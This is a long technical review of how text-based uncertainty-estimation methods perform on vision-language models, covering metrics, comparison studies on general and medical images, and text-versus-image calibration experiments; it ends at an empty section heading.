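# How Well Text Uncertainty Methods Work on Vision-Language Models: The Comparative Evidence

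## Text uncertainty methods and how their transfer to images is tested

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. People use VLMs to read charts, describe photographs and answer questions about medical scans, but a wrong answer often reads just like a right one. Uncertainty estimation methods give each answer an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. A system can then withhold answers with high scores or pass them to a person. Researchers developed nearly all of these methods on text-only models, and it is still an open question how well they work when a question includes an image.

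### How a vision-language model answers

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) describes three components that modern VLMs generally share. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each small patch. A projection layer maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words, so that each patch enters the prompt much as a word would. The language model then processes the patches and question together, and each of its layers produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each position in the prompt. From the final hidden state, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete.

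The part of a VLM after the projection layer is an ordinary language model, so text uncertainty methods run on it with hardly any change. However, the image normally passes through the encoder only once, so every token of an answer, and every repeated answer to the same question, uses the same image vectors.

### The four families of methods

The methods use different information from the model, so they differ in the access they need and the number of times the model must run. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) measures this computation in runs per question, counting the generation of the answer as one run.

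- Token-probability methods use the probabilities that the model computed while writing its answer, for instance the token entropy, which is high when the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens. They need access to those probabilities but no extra run, unless the tester wants them at a higher temperature (a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random), which takes a second run.
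- Sampling methods draw several answers to the same question and measure how far they agree; semantic entropy, for example, first groups the answers that mean the same thing. Many versions need only the generated text, but Seifi and colleagues spent 6 to 11 runs per question on them, plus a separate language model to compare the meanings.
- Self-report methods ask the model how sure it is, and a stated confidence arrives in the same run as the answer and needs only the text. P(True), the probability that the model gives to "True" when shown its own answer, needs a second run and access to probabilities.
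- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to predict whether its answer is right. It needs access to the model's internals and a stock of labelled answers to learn from, but only one run, and Kogilathota and colleagues take their prediction before the model has written a single token.

The choice of uncertainty method often depends on which model outputs are available, before accuracy is considered. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine text methods on VLMs, but on Google's closed Gemini models it could compute only the four that work from sampled answers, because Gemini does not expose its token probabilities.

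### The baseline from text

The usual reference point for text is LM-Polygraph, a software library that runs almost thirty uncertainty methods under one protocol. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) used it on question answering, translation and summarisation. The paper's metric, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises as the most uncertain are discarded first, compared with the gain from a perfect ordering. A ratio of 1 matches the perfect ordering, 0 is no better than discarding at random, and a negative value is worse.

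The results show the clearest pattern when grouped by answer length. The table gives the ratio for five methods at four lengths, over two models. Sequence probability is the probability of the whole answer, and the degree matrix is a score based on how strongly each pair of sampled answers agrees.

| Method | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
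| Mean token entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Degree matrix | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.03 |

Token-probability methods perform best on very short answers, and sampling methods on long ones. The degree matrix, a sampling method, is already ahead at 7 to 24 characters, the length of a name or a short phrase. However, the table does not isolate length as the cause, because answer length also varies with the task. The shortest answers come largely from multiple-choice questions, where the model can only pick a letter and its samples have little room to disagree. The longest come from tasks such as arithmetic with written-out working.

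The poor performance of P(True) may also be specific to the models tested, which had 7 and 12 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that these models were too small to judge their own answers. In a separate test on instruction-tuned models, stated confidence did better than the other methods on multiple-choice questions but worse on free-form ones. Vashurin and colleagues recommend stated confidence only for larger models such as GPT-4o-mini.

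Newer text studies have changed some of these findings. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) tested sixteen methods on five models, including GPT-4.1. On clear questions with a single correct answer, stated confidence ranked second, with a rejection ratio of 0.61. On questions with several correct answers ("name one of the two factions"), it ranked last, with a ratio of 0.26. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) compared 21 methods on the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 models. The degree matrix and a close relative of it did best overall, but results varied by task and by whether the model reasoned before answering. Text studies therefore provide no fixed ranking of methods for VLMs to reproduce, but they do show a fairly firm effect of answer length and a sign that self-report improves with better models.

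### Why an image could break these methods

A perceptual error is a wrong answer caused by misreading the image rather than by faulty knowledge or reasoning. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) distinguishes five kinds: the wrong object, a wrong attribute such as colour, a wrong spatial relation, a wrong count, and misread text. *MMErroR* (2026) separates visual errors like these from misapplied knowledge, misunderstood questions and bad inference.

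*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) uses follow-up questions to separate a VLM's failure to recognise the subject of an image from its failure to know a fact about that subject. One VLM, shown Mukden Palace in Shenyang, placed it in Beijing, and on a follow-up question identified the building as the Forbidden City. In another case, the model recognised a pale tussock moth but gave the wrong native region. Across four VLMs, the models failed the recognition check on 6 to 26% of questions about plants and animals, and on 9 to 23% of questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. More often, they recognised the subject but lacked the fact, even when the question named the subject (51 to 64% and 37 to 38%, respectively). These datasets deliberately ask for outside knowledge, so the proportions will not hold for questions about what is plainly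 visible. A failed recognition check also doesn't always mean a perceptual error, since a model can see a moth clearly and not know what it is called.

A vision-language model can misread an image without showing any uncertainty, which makes the error hard for uncertainty methods to detect. When a text model lacks a fact, it often spreads its probability over several candidates and gives different answers when sampled repeatedly. Token entropy and semantic entropy detect this spread. But if the image vectors, or the language model's use of them, clearly indicate the wrong object, the token probabilities will be concentrated on the wrong answer. Ten sampled answers will agree because they all rest on the same reading of the image, and P(True) has the model check its answer against that same reading. A probe has a better chance in principle, because hidden states can carry information that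 never reaches the answer.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) shows six questions that three VLMs all answered wrongly with confidence above 0.99. Blurring the part of the image that the question was about left the output almost unchanged. Because the six are selected examples, they show that this failure occurs but not how common it is.

Zhang also tested where visual information is lost, using 83 questions for which blurring the relevant region hardly changed the output of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. A simple classifier trained on each model's vision encoder could tell blurred images from clean ones 72 to 79% of the time, but the model's top token changed on only 2 to 11% of the questions. The 2% is for Qwen3-VL-8B and was nearly guaranteed by how Zhang chose the questions. The results for the other five models, 6 to 11%, are better evidence that the encoder can capture a change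 that the language model then doesn't use.

The language prior, meaning the answer a model would favour from the wording of the question alone, often fills the gap. A model asked for the colour of a banana can answer "yellow" without using the picture, and will be wrong if the banana is green. In a small test, *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) asked several models which of four things was visible in an image, but attached no image. GPT-5 chose a person's arm and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall. The question demanded a single phrase, which left little room to object, but the test shows how readily models can give a plausible answer without visual evidence.

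*Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi et al., 2026) argues that existing scores cannot detect when an answer is driven by the language prior, because they are computed only with the image present and have nothing to compare against. Such an answer can still be correct, so a test that checks only whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones will reward low uncertainty on a lucky guess.

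### How the studies score a method

Most comparisons use the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. For example, if three right answers score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two wrong answers score 0.5 and 0.9, there are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer scores higher in every pair except 0.5 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ordering gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that right answers tend to get higher uncertainty scores than wrong ones. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten would not change it.

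Coverage at 20% risk is closer to what a deployed system needs. It is the largest share of questions the system can answer with at most 20% of those answers wrong. When the same five answers are ordered from least to most uncertain, the first two are right. Adding the third raises the error rate to one in three, and adding the fourth lowers it to one in four. Both rates exceed 20%, so coverage is two out of five, or 40%.

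This measure depends heavily on the model's accuracy, so a more accurate model will raise coverage even if the uncertainty method has not improved. Seifi and colleagues point out that even with a perfect ranking, coverage cannot exceed *a*/(1 − *r*), where *a* is accuracy and *r* is the permitted risk. At a permitted risk of 20%, a model that is right 62% of the time can therefore reach at most 0.62/0.8, or about 78%.

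Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. If the two match, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 60 answers and gets 42 of them right (70%), and gives 60% confidence to 40 answers and gets 24 right (60%). The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

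AUROC is more informative than ECE for comparing methods, because a method can have a low ECE without separating correct answers from incorrect ones. A model that gave its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. Seifi and colleagues got a similar result after using a separate calibration set to convert every method's scores into probabilities. All the methods had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.13, no better than predicting the same error rate for every question.

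### Wrong answers and unclear inputs

The same metric can serve two different tests. Error detection, which Seifi and colleagues measure, tests whether the uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones. Input-uncertainty detection tests whether the score separates unclear images or questions from clear ones, whether or not the answer is right. Wang and colleagues do this with VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people, by comparing a clean set with items that have a blurred image, a vague question or a mismatch between the two.

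Both groups report AUROC, but their figures measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show which setting suits semantic entropy better. The method scores 0.85 at spotting poor images on Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the tests by Wang and colleagues, and 0.73 on short answers, averaged over twelve models, in those by Seifi and colleagues.

A sharp photograph that the model confidently misreads is a central case for error detection. In an input-uncertainty test, it belongs to the clean set, where a high uncertainty score would count against the method. Wang and colleagues themselves treat detecting errors and detecting input uncertainty as distinct abilities. When they altered images and questions, the rise in uncertainty identified answers that changed from right to wrong with a median AUROC of only 0.60.

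The distinction also matters in text. Goloburda and colleagues mixed underspecified questions, where the right response is to ask for clarification, into a set of clear ones. The rejection ratio of all sixteen methods fell by 0.11 to 0.22.

### What would count as transfer

The most literal standard of transfer is that a method should reach a similar AUROC with images as without. This is also the hardest standard to check, because the comparison requires the same model, questions of similar difficulty and the same way of marking answers. Seifi and colleagues leave a matched comparison with text-only models to future work, and the LM-Polygraph figures can't be used instead because they are rejection ratios rather than AUROCs.

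A similar *ranking* of methods is easier to establish, because each study compares its methods on the same answers and the choice of metric matters less. The comparison has to hold answer length roughly constant, because in text the ranking changes early as answers get longer. A similar ranking can also make the methods look better than they are, since it would stay the same even if every method lost half its value on images.

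Another test of transfer is whether the methods fail on images in the same ways as on text. If sequence probability becomes less reliable on long answers about pictures, and P(True) is poor in small VLMs and better in large ones, then the language model is probably responsible and the lessons from text carry over. If ten sampled answers agree on the same misread object, those lessons may not apply, because text benchmarks don't test for this failure.

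## The main comparison studies and their overall results

Three studies from 2026 tested enough text methods on enough VLMs to rank the methods. Seifi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used general images. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) used medical images in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (visual question answering). The rankings differ, in large part because the groups asked for different kinds of answers and wanted the scores to detect different things.

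### Design of the three studies

Model sizes in the table are in billions of parameters (B).

| | Seifi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Fazla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 12 open models, 2B to 72B | 6 open models, 7B to 27B, and 3 closed Gemini models | 11 open models, 4B to 72B, and GPT-4.1-Mini |
| Questions | 3,320 from five general benchmarks | 572 from VizWiz, 150 from VQAv2, 600 from CLEVR | 1,680 medical questions from GMAI-MMBench |
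| Answers | From one option number to several sentences | Free-form, cut to 20 tokens | One of 2 to 5 options |
| Methods | Token probability, sampling and self-report | Nine text methods from the same families, and five VLM-specific methods | Eight methods based on token probability, sampling or both |
| What the score should detect | Wrong answers | Unclear images or questions | Wrong answers |

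Seifi and colleagues chose their benchmarks to vary answer length. For short answers, they used ScienceQA and MMMU, which are multiple-choice, and MM-Vet, where the model answers briefly in its own words. They also took 200 questions from FSVQA, which requires a complete sentence. For long answers, they used the 60 open-ended questions of LLaVA-Bench and ran MM-Vet again with an instruction to answer in detail. Their averages give each question set equal weight, so the 60 questions from LLaVA-Bench count as much as the 2,017 from ScienceQA.

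The main test by Wang and colleagues compares 150 clear VizWiz items with 150 that have poor images, 150 that have vague or subjective questions, and 122 that have questions that the image is not enough to settle. They also took clean items from VQAv2 and CLEVR and degraded them with 15 types of edit, from blur to typing errors. The five VLM-specific methods use the image directly, for example by masking part of it. The researchers ran these methods on fewer models and compared each only with a simpler version of itself.

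Fazla and colleagues used 210 questions for each of eight kinds of medical image, including CT, MRI and microscopy. They shuffled the answer options up to four times, sampled ten responses per question and counted the majority choice as the model's answer. They tested no self-report methods, such as P(True) or stated confidence. Only Seifi and colleagues tested stated confidence. The only probe tested in the three studies is one of the VLM-specific methods.

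The studies have little else in common that would allow a direct comparison. Any two of them share only one model. Seifi and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, Wang and colleagues at 0.7, and Fazla and colleagues at 0.6, and a lower temperature makes the samples less likely to disagree.

### The leading method changes with answer length

No method performed best in all the tests by Seifi and colleagues. The table gives the AUROC of the best method in each family, averaged over the twelve models, and the number of model runs that method needs per question.

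| Family | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability (token entropy) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 2 |
| Sampling (kernel language entropy) | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 11 |
| Self-report (P(True)) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 2 |

Kernel language entropy (KLE) refines semantic entropy by measuring how much each pair of sampled answers agrees, instead of sorting the answers into fixed groups. The token entropy figures use the most uncertain token in the answer, except for sentences, where the mean over all tokens did slightly better. These figures come from a second run at temperature 1.0. Entropy from the run that produced the answer reached only 0.62 on short answers.

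Seifi and colleagues recommend token entropy for short answers because it takes little compute. KLE scores very slightly higher on average but takes more than five times as much compute. The results varied by benchmark. The two methods were about level on ScienceQA (0.79 and 0.78), while token entropy led on MMMU by 0.72 to 0.68. KLE led by 0.81 to 0.74 on MM-Vet, where the model writes its own answer. I expect the better choice to depend on whether the model is picking an option or writing a phrase, as well as on answer length.

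Seifi and colleagues tested the effect of question format by removing the answer options from ScienceQA and MMMU for their four largest models. KLE rose from 0.73 to 0.81 and token entropy from 0.76 to 0.79, which put KLE slightly ahead.

Length had a much larger effect. MM-Vet and its long version contain the same questions and images, and accuracy was almost the same on both (55.4% and 54.6%). When the models answered at length, token entropy's score fell from 0.74 to 0.57, while P(True)'s rose from 0.63 to 0.73. KLE fell from 0.81 to 0.75 but still scored highest. This is the best evidence in the study that answer length itself changes the ranking, because the other comparisons also change the questions.

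P(True)'s lead on sentences is less secure because it is a gap of 0.04 on 200 questions from a single dataset. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds changed the AUROCs by at most 0.01, but did not test how much they would change with different questions. The long-answer results are also mixed. On LLaVA-Bench, the highest score (0.75) went to VL-Uncertainty, which blurs the image and rephrases the question before sampling each answer.

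Across all benchmarks, KLE averaged 0.74, P(True) and semantic entropy each averaged 0.71, token entropy 0.67, and stated confidence 0.60. The pattern by length resembles that in text, except that P(True) did much better here than in the LM-Polygraph tests. Model size may partly explain this, since P(True) improved with size in the tests by Seifi and colleagues.

### Ranking and calibration on medical images

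On multiple-choice medical questions, a simple token-probability score called label negative log-likelihood (label NLL) was the best overall at separating right from wrong answers. It uses only the probability of the option letter the model chose. Fazla and colleagues found it among the best methods on 11 of their 12 models. Its AUROC averaged 0.62 across the 12 models, compared with 0.59 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for two methods that convert sampled answers into vectors and measure their spread. Label NLL's performance varied widely between models, with an AUROC of 0.72 on Qwen2.5-VL-72B but 0.49, no better than guessing, on Molmo-7B.

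These figures are lower than those from general images, and the questions were hard for the models, which answered 34 to 47% correctly. The gap is smaller for Qwen2-VL-7B, the only model that both groups tested. On MMMU, token entropy and semantic entropy both scored 0.70. On the medical questions, label NLL scored 0.66 and semantic entropy 0.64. In both cases, a single token probability did about as well as ten sampled answers.

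No method led on both ranking and calibration. PRO, which computes an entropy from the probabilities of the sampled answers, had the lowest average ECE, 0.22, but its average AUROC was only 0.59. Label NLL had an average ECE of 0.30, and its ECE exceeded 0.5 on the two MedGemma models, which Google trained for medicine. The best-calibrated method also varied by model. PRO was among the best on all the Qwen models, while one of the vector-spread methods did best on the Molmo models.

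The calibration results deserve less weight than the ranking results. ECE requires a confidence between 0 and 1, but several of these scores have no upper limit, so Fazla and colleagues rescaled them using their minimum and maximum. Each ECE therefore partly reflects the rescaling. Developers can correct a badly scaled score by fitting a conversion to labelled answers, as Seifi and colleagues did, but rescaling cannot fix a score that orders answers badly.

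Fazla and colleagues also replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 percentage points, but average uncertainty rarely rose to match, and it fell for some combinations of model and method. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from a tendency to avoid "none" options whatever the image shows. Even so, a system that relied on these scores would have had little warning that accuracy had dropped.

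The scores on the *original* questions were more useful. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, label NLL predicted with an AUROC of 0.65 which right answers would turn wrong after the replacement. The AUROC was 0.80 in a milder test that added the "none" option but kept the correct one.

### The ranking for unclear inputs

Semantic entropy did best at detecting unclear inputs. Its AUROC averaged 0.81 across the six open models and three kinds of unclear input in the study by Wang and colleagues. Sequence probability, mean token entropy and lexical similarity (the overlap in wording between sampled answers) each averaged 0.78. The degree matrix, which did so well on text, averaged 0.74.

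A lead of 0.03 on one model would mean little, since the margin of error on each AUROC is 0.04 to 0.07. But semantic entropy was most often the best method in 15 of the 18 combinations of open model and input type. On the Gemini models, where only four methods were available, lexical similarity was most often the best in seven of nine combinations.

P(True) averages 0.45, so it tended to give unclear inputs *lower* uncertainty than clear ones. This may be reasonable, because a model can correctly rate an answer like "the photo is too blurred to tell" as true. Gemma 4 12B, for example, declined to answer 71% of the questions with poor images. Such refusals also differ in length from ordinary answers, so some of the high AUROCs for other methods may partly reflect answer length.

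Methods designed for VLMs did not clearly improve on the text methods. Wang and colleagues found that the five they tested beat their simpler versions only in some settings, and that VL-Uncertainty mostly did worse than semantic entropy when both used the same sampling procedure. In the error-detection tests by Seifi and colleagues, VL-Uncertainty and semantic entropy both averaged 0.71 overall.

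### How many questions a system could answer

The results look considerably worse when measured by coverage at 20% risk.

The models in the study by Seifi and colleagues were right 61% of the time on average. Suppose such a model answers 100 questions, and a perfect uncertainty score ranks its 61 right answers ahead of its 39 wrong ones. If up to 20% of accepted answers may be wrong, the system can accept all 61 right answers and 15 wrong ones, an error rate of 19.7%. A 16th wrong answer would raise the rate to 20.8%. The system can therefore accept at most about 76 answers in 100, which agrees with the formula *a*/(1 − *r*) = 0.61/0.80 = 0.76, where *a* is the model's accuracy and *r* is the allowed error rate.

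The table compares this ceiling with the best coverage that any single method reached.

| Answer length | Accuracy | Ceiling | Best coverage | Method | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 62.0% | 0.78 | 0.51 | KLE | 66% |
| Sentence | 68.7% | 0.86 | 0.65 | P(True) | 76% |
| Long | 55.6% | 0.70 | 0.36 | P(True) | 52% |

When answers are long, a system would have to withhold almost two-thirds of them to keep the error rate among the rest at 20%, which is still high for medicine or driving.

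The figure for short answers overstates how well the methods work, because it averages over very different benchmarks. The models got 85% of ScienceQA right, so on average they could answer every question and stay within the 20% error limit without any uncertainty score. On MMMU, accuracy was 46% and the highest possible coverage was 0.57, but no method achieved an average coverage above 0.20. KLE, the best method for short answers overall, reached only 0.08.

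Coverage and AUROC can also favour different methods. On long answers, KLE had the higher AUROC (0.74 against 0.72), but P(True) had the higher coverage (0.36 against 0.33). AUROC counts every pair of right and wrong answers equally, whereas coverage at a fixed risk depends mainly on the answers with the lowest uncertainty, so a few confident errors can reduce it sharply. A method that only gives the model the option of replying "unknown" had zero coverage on long answers, because it cannot rank the remaining answers.

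Seifi and colleagues attribute the gap below the ceiling to confidently wrong answers that none of the methods ranks as uncertain. Misreading an image could cause such errors, but they did not sort the errors by cause, so their results do not show how many were perceptual.

### A router based on answer length

Since different methods lead at different lengths, Seifi and colleagues built a router that chooses the method after the model has answered. It works as follows:

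1. The model answers the question, and the router counts the words.
2. If there are five words or fewer, the model runs again at temperature 1.0, and the score is the highest token entropy. For anything longer, the score is based on P(True).
3. The router converts the score into an estimated probability of error. It uses a separate conversion for answers of up to 5, 6 to 60 and more than 60 words, which puts entropy and P(True) on a common scale.
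4. In an optional abstention check, the model gets the question again with an instruction to return "unknown" if it cannot answer confidently. If it does so, the router gives the original answer an error probability of 1.

Without the abstention check, the router had an average AUROC of 0.74, matching KLE, the best single method, with two runs per question instead of KLE's eleven. With the check, it used three runs per question and its AUROC rose to 0.79. The improvement was largest for sentences (0.72 to 0.79) and short answers (0.76 to 0.81), and smallest for long answers (0.73 to 0.74), where the models seldom abstained.

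So routing saves computation, and the whole AUROC lead comes from the abstention check. This makes the comparison with KLE somewhat uneven, because Seifi and colleagues do not report KLE with the same check added. The check improved every version of the router they tried by 0.03 to 0.05, and it might well do the same for KLE alone.

Average coverage was 0.48 with or without the check, compared with 0.46 for KLE. Most of the answers the check caught were probably already too uncertain for the system to accept, so ranking them even lower improves the AUROC but does not let the system answer more questions.

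The router also needs a test on new data, because Seifi and colleagues chose its methods using results from the same benchmarks they evaluated it on. The questions for fitting the conversions also came from those benchmarks. The exact design made little difference, though, since using semantic entropy or KLE for the longest answers changed the AUROC by at most 0.01.

The router also cannot run on the Gemini models as Wang and colleagues accessed them, because token entropy and P(True) both need token probabilities. KLE and the abstention check need only generated text, so the two together could substitute for the router, but they would take about twelve runs per question. Seifi and colleagues leave substitutes for closed models to future work.

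### The missing comparison with text

None of the three studies tested its models on the same questions in text form, so their results cannot show how much worse a method performs when the information is in an image.

Related work does not isolate the effect of input type. *Mind the Gap* (2025) benchmarks uncertainty methods on text-only clinical questions, but its questions and models differ from those of Fazla and colleagues. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) applies semantic entropy and other text uncertainty scores to questions about images, audio and video. It uses a different model for each input type, so any difference in results could come from the models.

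An earlier study, *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (Ding, Ni and Bi, 2025), does include a matched comparison, but only for stated confidence. It compared three VLMs with the language models they are based on, using parallel questions that gave the VLMs an image and the language models only text. The VLMs got fewer questions right, but they were also less confident, and their confidence matched their correctness better. No later study seems to have extended this design to token probabilities and sampled answers.

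## The same problem given as text and as an image

The most direct test of transfer gives one model the same problem twice, once as text and once as a picture. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on stated confidence, using IsoBench, a benchmark covering mathematics, chess, science and graph algorithms. A function appears as a plotted curve or a formula, a chess game as a picture of the board or a list of moves, and a network as a drawing or a table of its connections. Fourteen VLMs reasoned step by step, answered, and stated a confidence between 0 and 100%.

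The text and image versions of each problem match closely but not perfectly. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) uses formulas for the text versions instead of the computer code that IsoBench also supplies, because an advantage for text could otherwise be an advantage for code. Xuan and colleagues also used formulas, but their chess pairs are less evenly matched. In one example, the model has to name the winner, and the list of moves ends with the symbol for checkmate, which reveals the answer.

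### ECE mostly follows accuracy

The table gives results for five of the models over all four subjects.

| Model | Accuracy, image / text | ECE, image / text | AUROC, image / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2% / 85.9% | 0.216 / 0.131 | 0.57 / 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.7% / 78.2% | 0.431 / 0.200 | 0.55 / 0.73 |
| InternVL3-78B | 54.1% / 76.8% | 0.412 / 0.198 | 0.55 / 0.80 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.2% / 44.2% | 0.389 / 0.470 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
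| o3 | 79.5% / 89.7% | 0.037 / 0.081 | 0.75 / 0.93 |

Twelve of the 14 models had a higher ECE on images, so Xuan and colleagues are right to conclude that most VLMs are worse calibrated when they reason from pictures. But a higher ECE doesn't necessarily mean that a model's confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0.1 if it gets 80% right and 0.3 if it gets 60% right. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

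Real models come close to this. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) notes that earlier text research found most stated confidence figures fall between 80 and 100%. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) reports that larger language models are better calibrated mainly because they are more accurate, not because they are less overconfident.

The IsoBench figures fit the same explanation. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. By this estimate, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's average confidence was about 97% on images and 98% on text, even though its accuracy was 24.5 points lower on images. For ten of the 14 models, the difference in ECE between images and text is within about 0.03 of the difference in accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B, which was *more* accurate on images,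 also had a lower ECE on them.

This is still a fault, because a model that reads graphs less reliably than formulas should be less confident about graphs. But the fault is in the average level of confidence, which a developer can correct by fitting a separate conversion for image questions.

The reversed result for o3 has a different cause. On mathematics given as text, o3 got 99.3% right and had an ECE of 0.075. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.007 of that ECE. The rest came from underconfidence in answers that were nearly all correct. The lower overall ECE on images therefore doesn't mean that o3's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better there, and its AUROC was lower on images.

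### AUROC on the same pairs

AUROC ignores the average level of confidence, so it is the better test here of whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Xuan and colleagues report it in an appendix, and at first sight it is much lower on images. It averaged 0.74 on text and 0.58 on images, and was higher on text for 13 of the 14 models.

However, these figures pool four subjects of very different difficulty, which can create a gap by itself. For example, a model might answer 100 mathematics questions, always stating 99% confidence, and 100 chess questions, always stating 95%. Its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either subject. With GPT-4.1's accuracy on text (99% in mathematics and 51% in chess), the pooled AUROC would be 0.82, because nearly all the errors would be in chess. With GPT-4.1's accuracy on images (84% and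 45%), more of the errors would be in mathematics, and the AUROC would fall to 0.71 even though the stated confidence was the same.

Pooling the subjects seems to have widened the gap between text and images. GPT-4.1's pooled AUROC was 0.20 higher on text than on images, but the difference within any one subject was at most 0.08. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B and o3, the pooled gap was also larger than the gap in any single subject.

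Chess and algorithms give the most useful comparisons within a subject, because several models made almost no errors on mathematics or science in text form. In chess, the AUROC averaged over the 14 models was 0.73 on text and 0.65 on images. In algorithms, it was 0.63 on text and 0.59 on images. These drops of 0.08 and 0.04 are between a quarter and a half of the pooled gap. Even they may be too high, because the chess questions combine naming the winner with puzzles that the best models almost never solve. Stated confidence is probably somewhat worse at detecting errors on IsoBench images than on text, but the difference is much smaller than one would conclude from either the ECE or the pooled AUROC.

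### Questions printed inside the image

Xuan and colleagues also tested a smaller change of form on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images from many academic subjects. In one version, the model received the question as text alongside its images, and in the other, the whole question was part of a single picture.

Giving the questions as images worsened ECE but left AUROC nearly unchanged. Accuracy fell for all 14 models, by 1 to 12 points, and ECE rose for all of them, by 0.02 to 0.11. AUROC averaged 0.66 in both versions, and no model's AUROC changed by more than 0.04. The models made more mistakes but were, on average, no better or worse at telling which answers were wrong. Both versions need the images, so this result covers only the reading of printed questions and is little evidence about misread scenes.

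A third comparison used Visual SimpleQA, a set of factual questions asked with text alone or with an image. All 13 models tested were less accurate with the image, but the AUROC fell for only six of them, including o3 (0.92 to 0.84), and rose for seven, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.71 to 0.79). These mixed results suggest that images don't consistently damage self-knowledge.

### Words replaced by pictures

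Because so much of the ECE gap follows accuracy, the size of the accuracy loss in newer models matters. Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on 42 models in *TokenSwap*. They took MMLU, a text benchmark of exam questions, and replaced words such as "cards" and "gas tank" with generated pictures, leaving the rest of each question as text. They kept a question only if Gemini 2.0 Flash answered it correctly as text, failed with those words removed, and succeeded again with captions of the pictures in their place. The final set has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each.

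Every model did worse when the problems were given as images rather than text, by an average of 19.6 percentage points. The loss was 10.1 points for models trained to reason before answering and 25.5 points for the others.

| Model | Text | With pictures | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 92.6% | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6% | 91.4% | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.2% | 88.7% | 8.5 |
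| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 76.1% | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 90.9% | 73.1% | 17.8 |
| InternVL2-8B | 76.7% | 29.4% | 47.4 |

Hua and colleagues ran two controls on nine of the models that help show where the accuracy loss comes from. An image takes up far more tokens than the word it replaces, so they first restored the words and added blank white images of the same size. Accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only result, which rules out input length as the main cause. They then replaced each word with a picture of the *printed word*. GPT-4.1 scored 90.6%, compared with 92.5% on text and 76.1% with ordinary pictures. For seven of the nine models, most of the loss came from difficulty recognising what a picture showed. For the other two, InternVL3-1B and LLaVA-OV-7B, almost all of the loss occurred even when the images showed printed words.

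Some of the pictures may be unclear. Two people who had to pick the intended concept from four options were right 92% and 89% of the time, and a question with several pictures is more likely to include one that is misread. But Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than six points on the same pictures, so unclear pictures are unlikely to explain most of a loss at least three times as large.

Hua and colleagues did not measure confidence. If stated confidence changes as little as it did for most models on IsoBench, a six-point drop in accuracy would raise ECE by about 0.06, and a 16-point drop by about 0.16. The calibration gap should therefore have narrowed on the best recent models, even if their confidence responds to the image no more than before.

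Comparing accuracy alone also misses some inconsistency, because a model can answer different questions correctly in each form. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) gave models the same questions as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. GPT-5-mini solved 8.7% of the questions in at least one form but not in all three, compared with 82.3% for Phi-4.

### Vision-language models without an image

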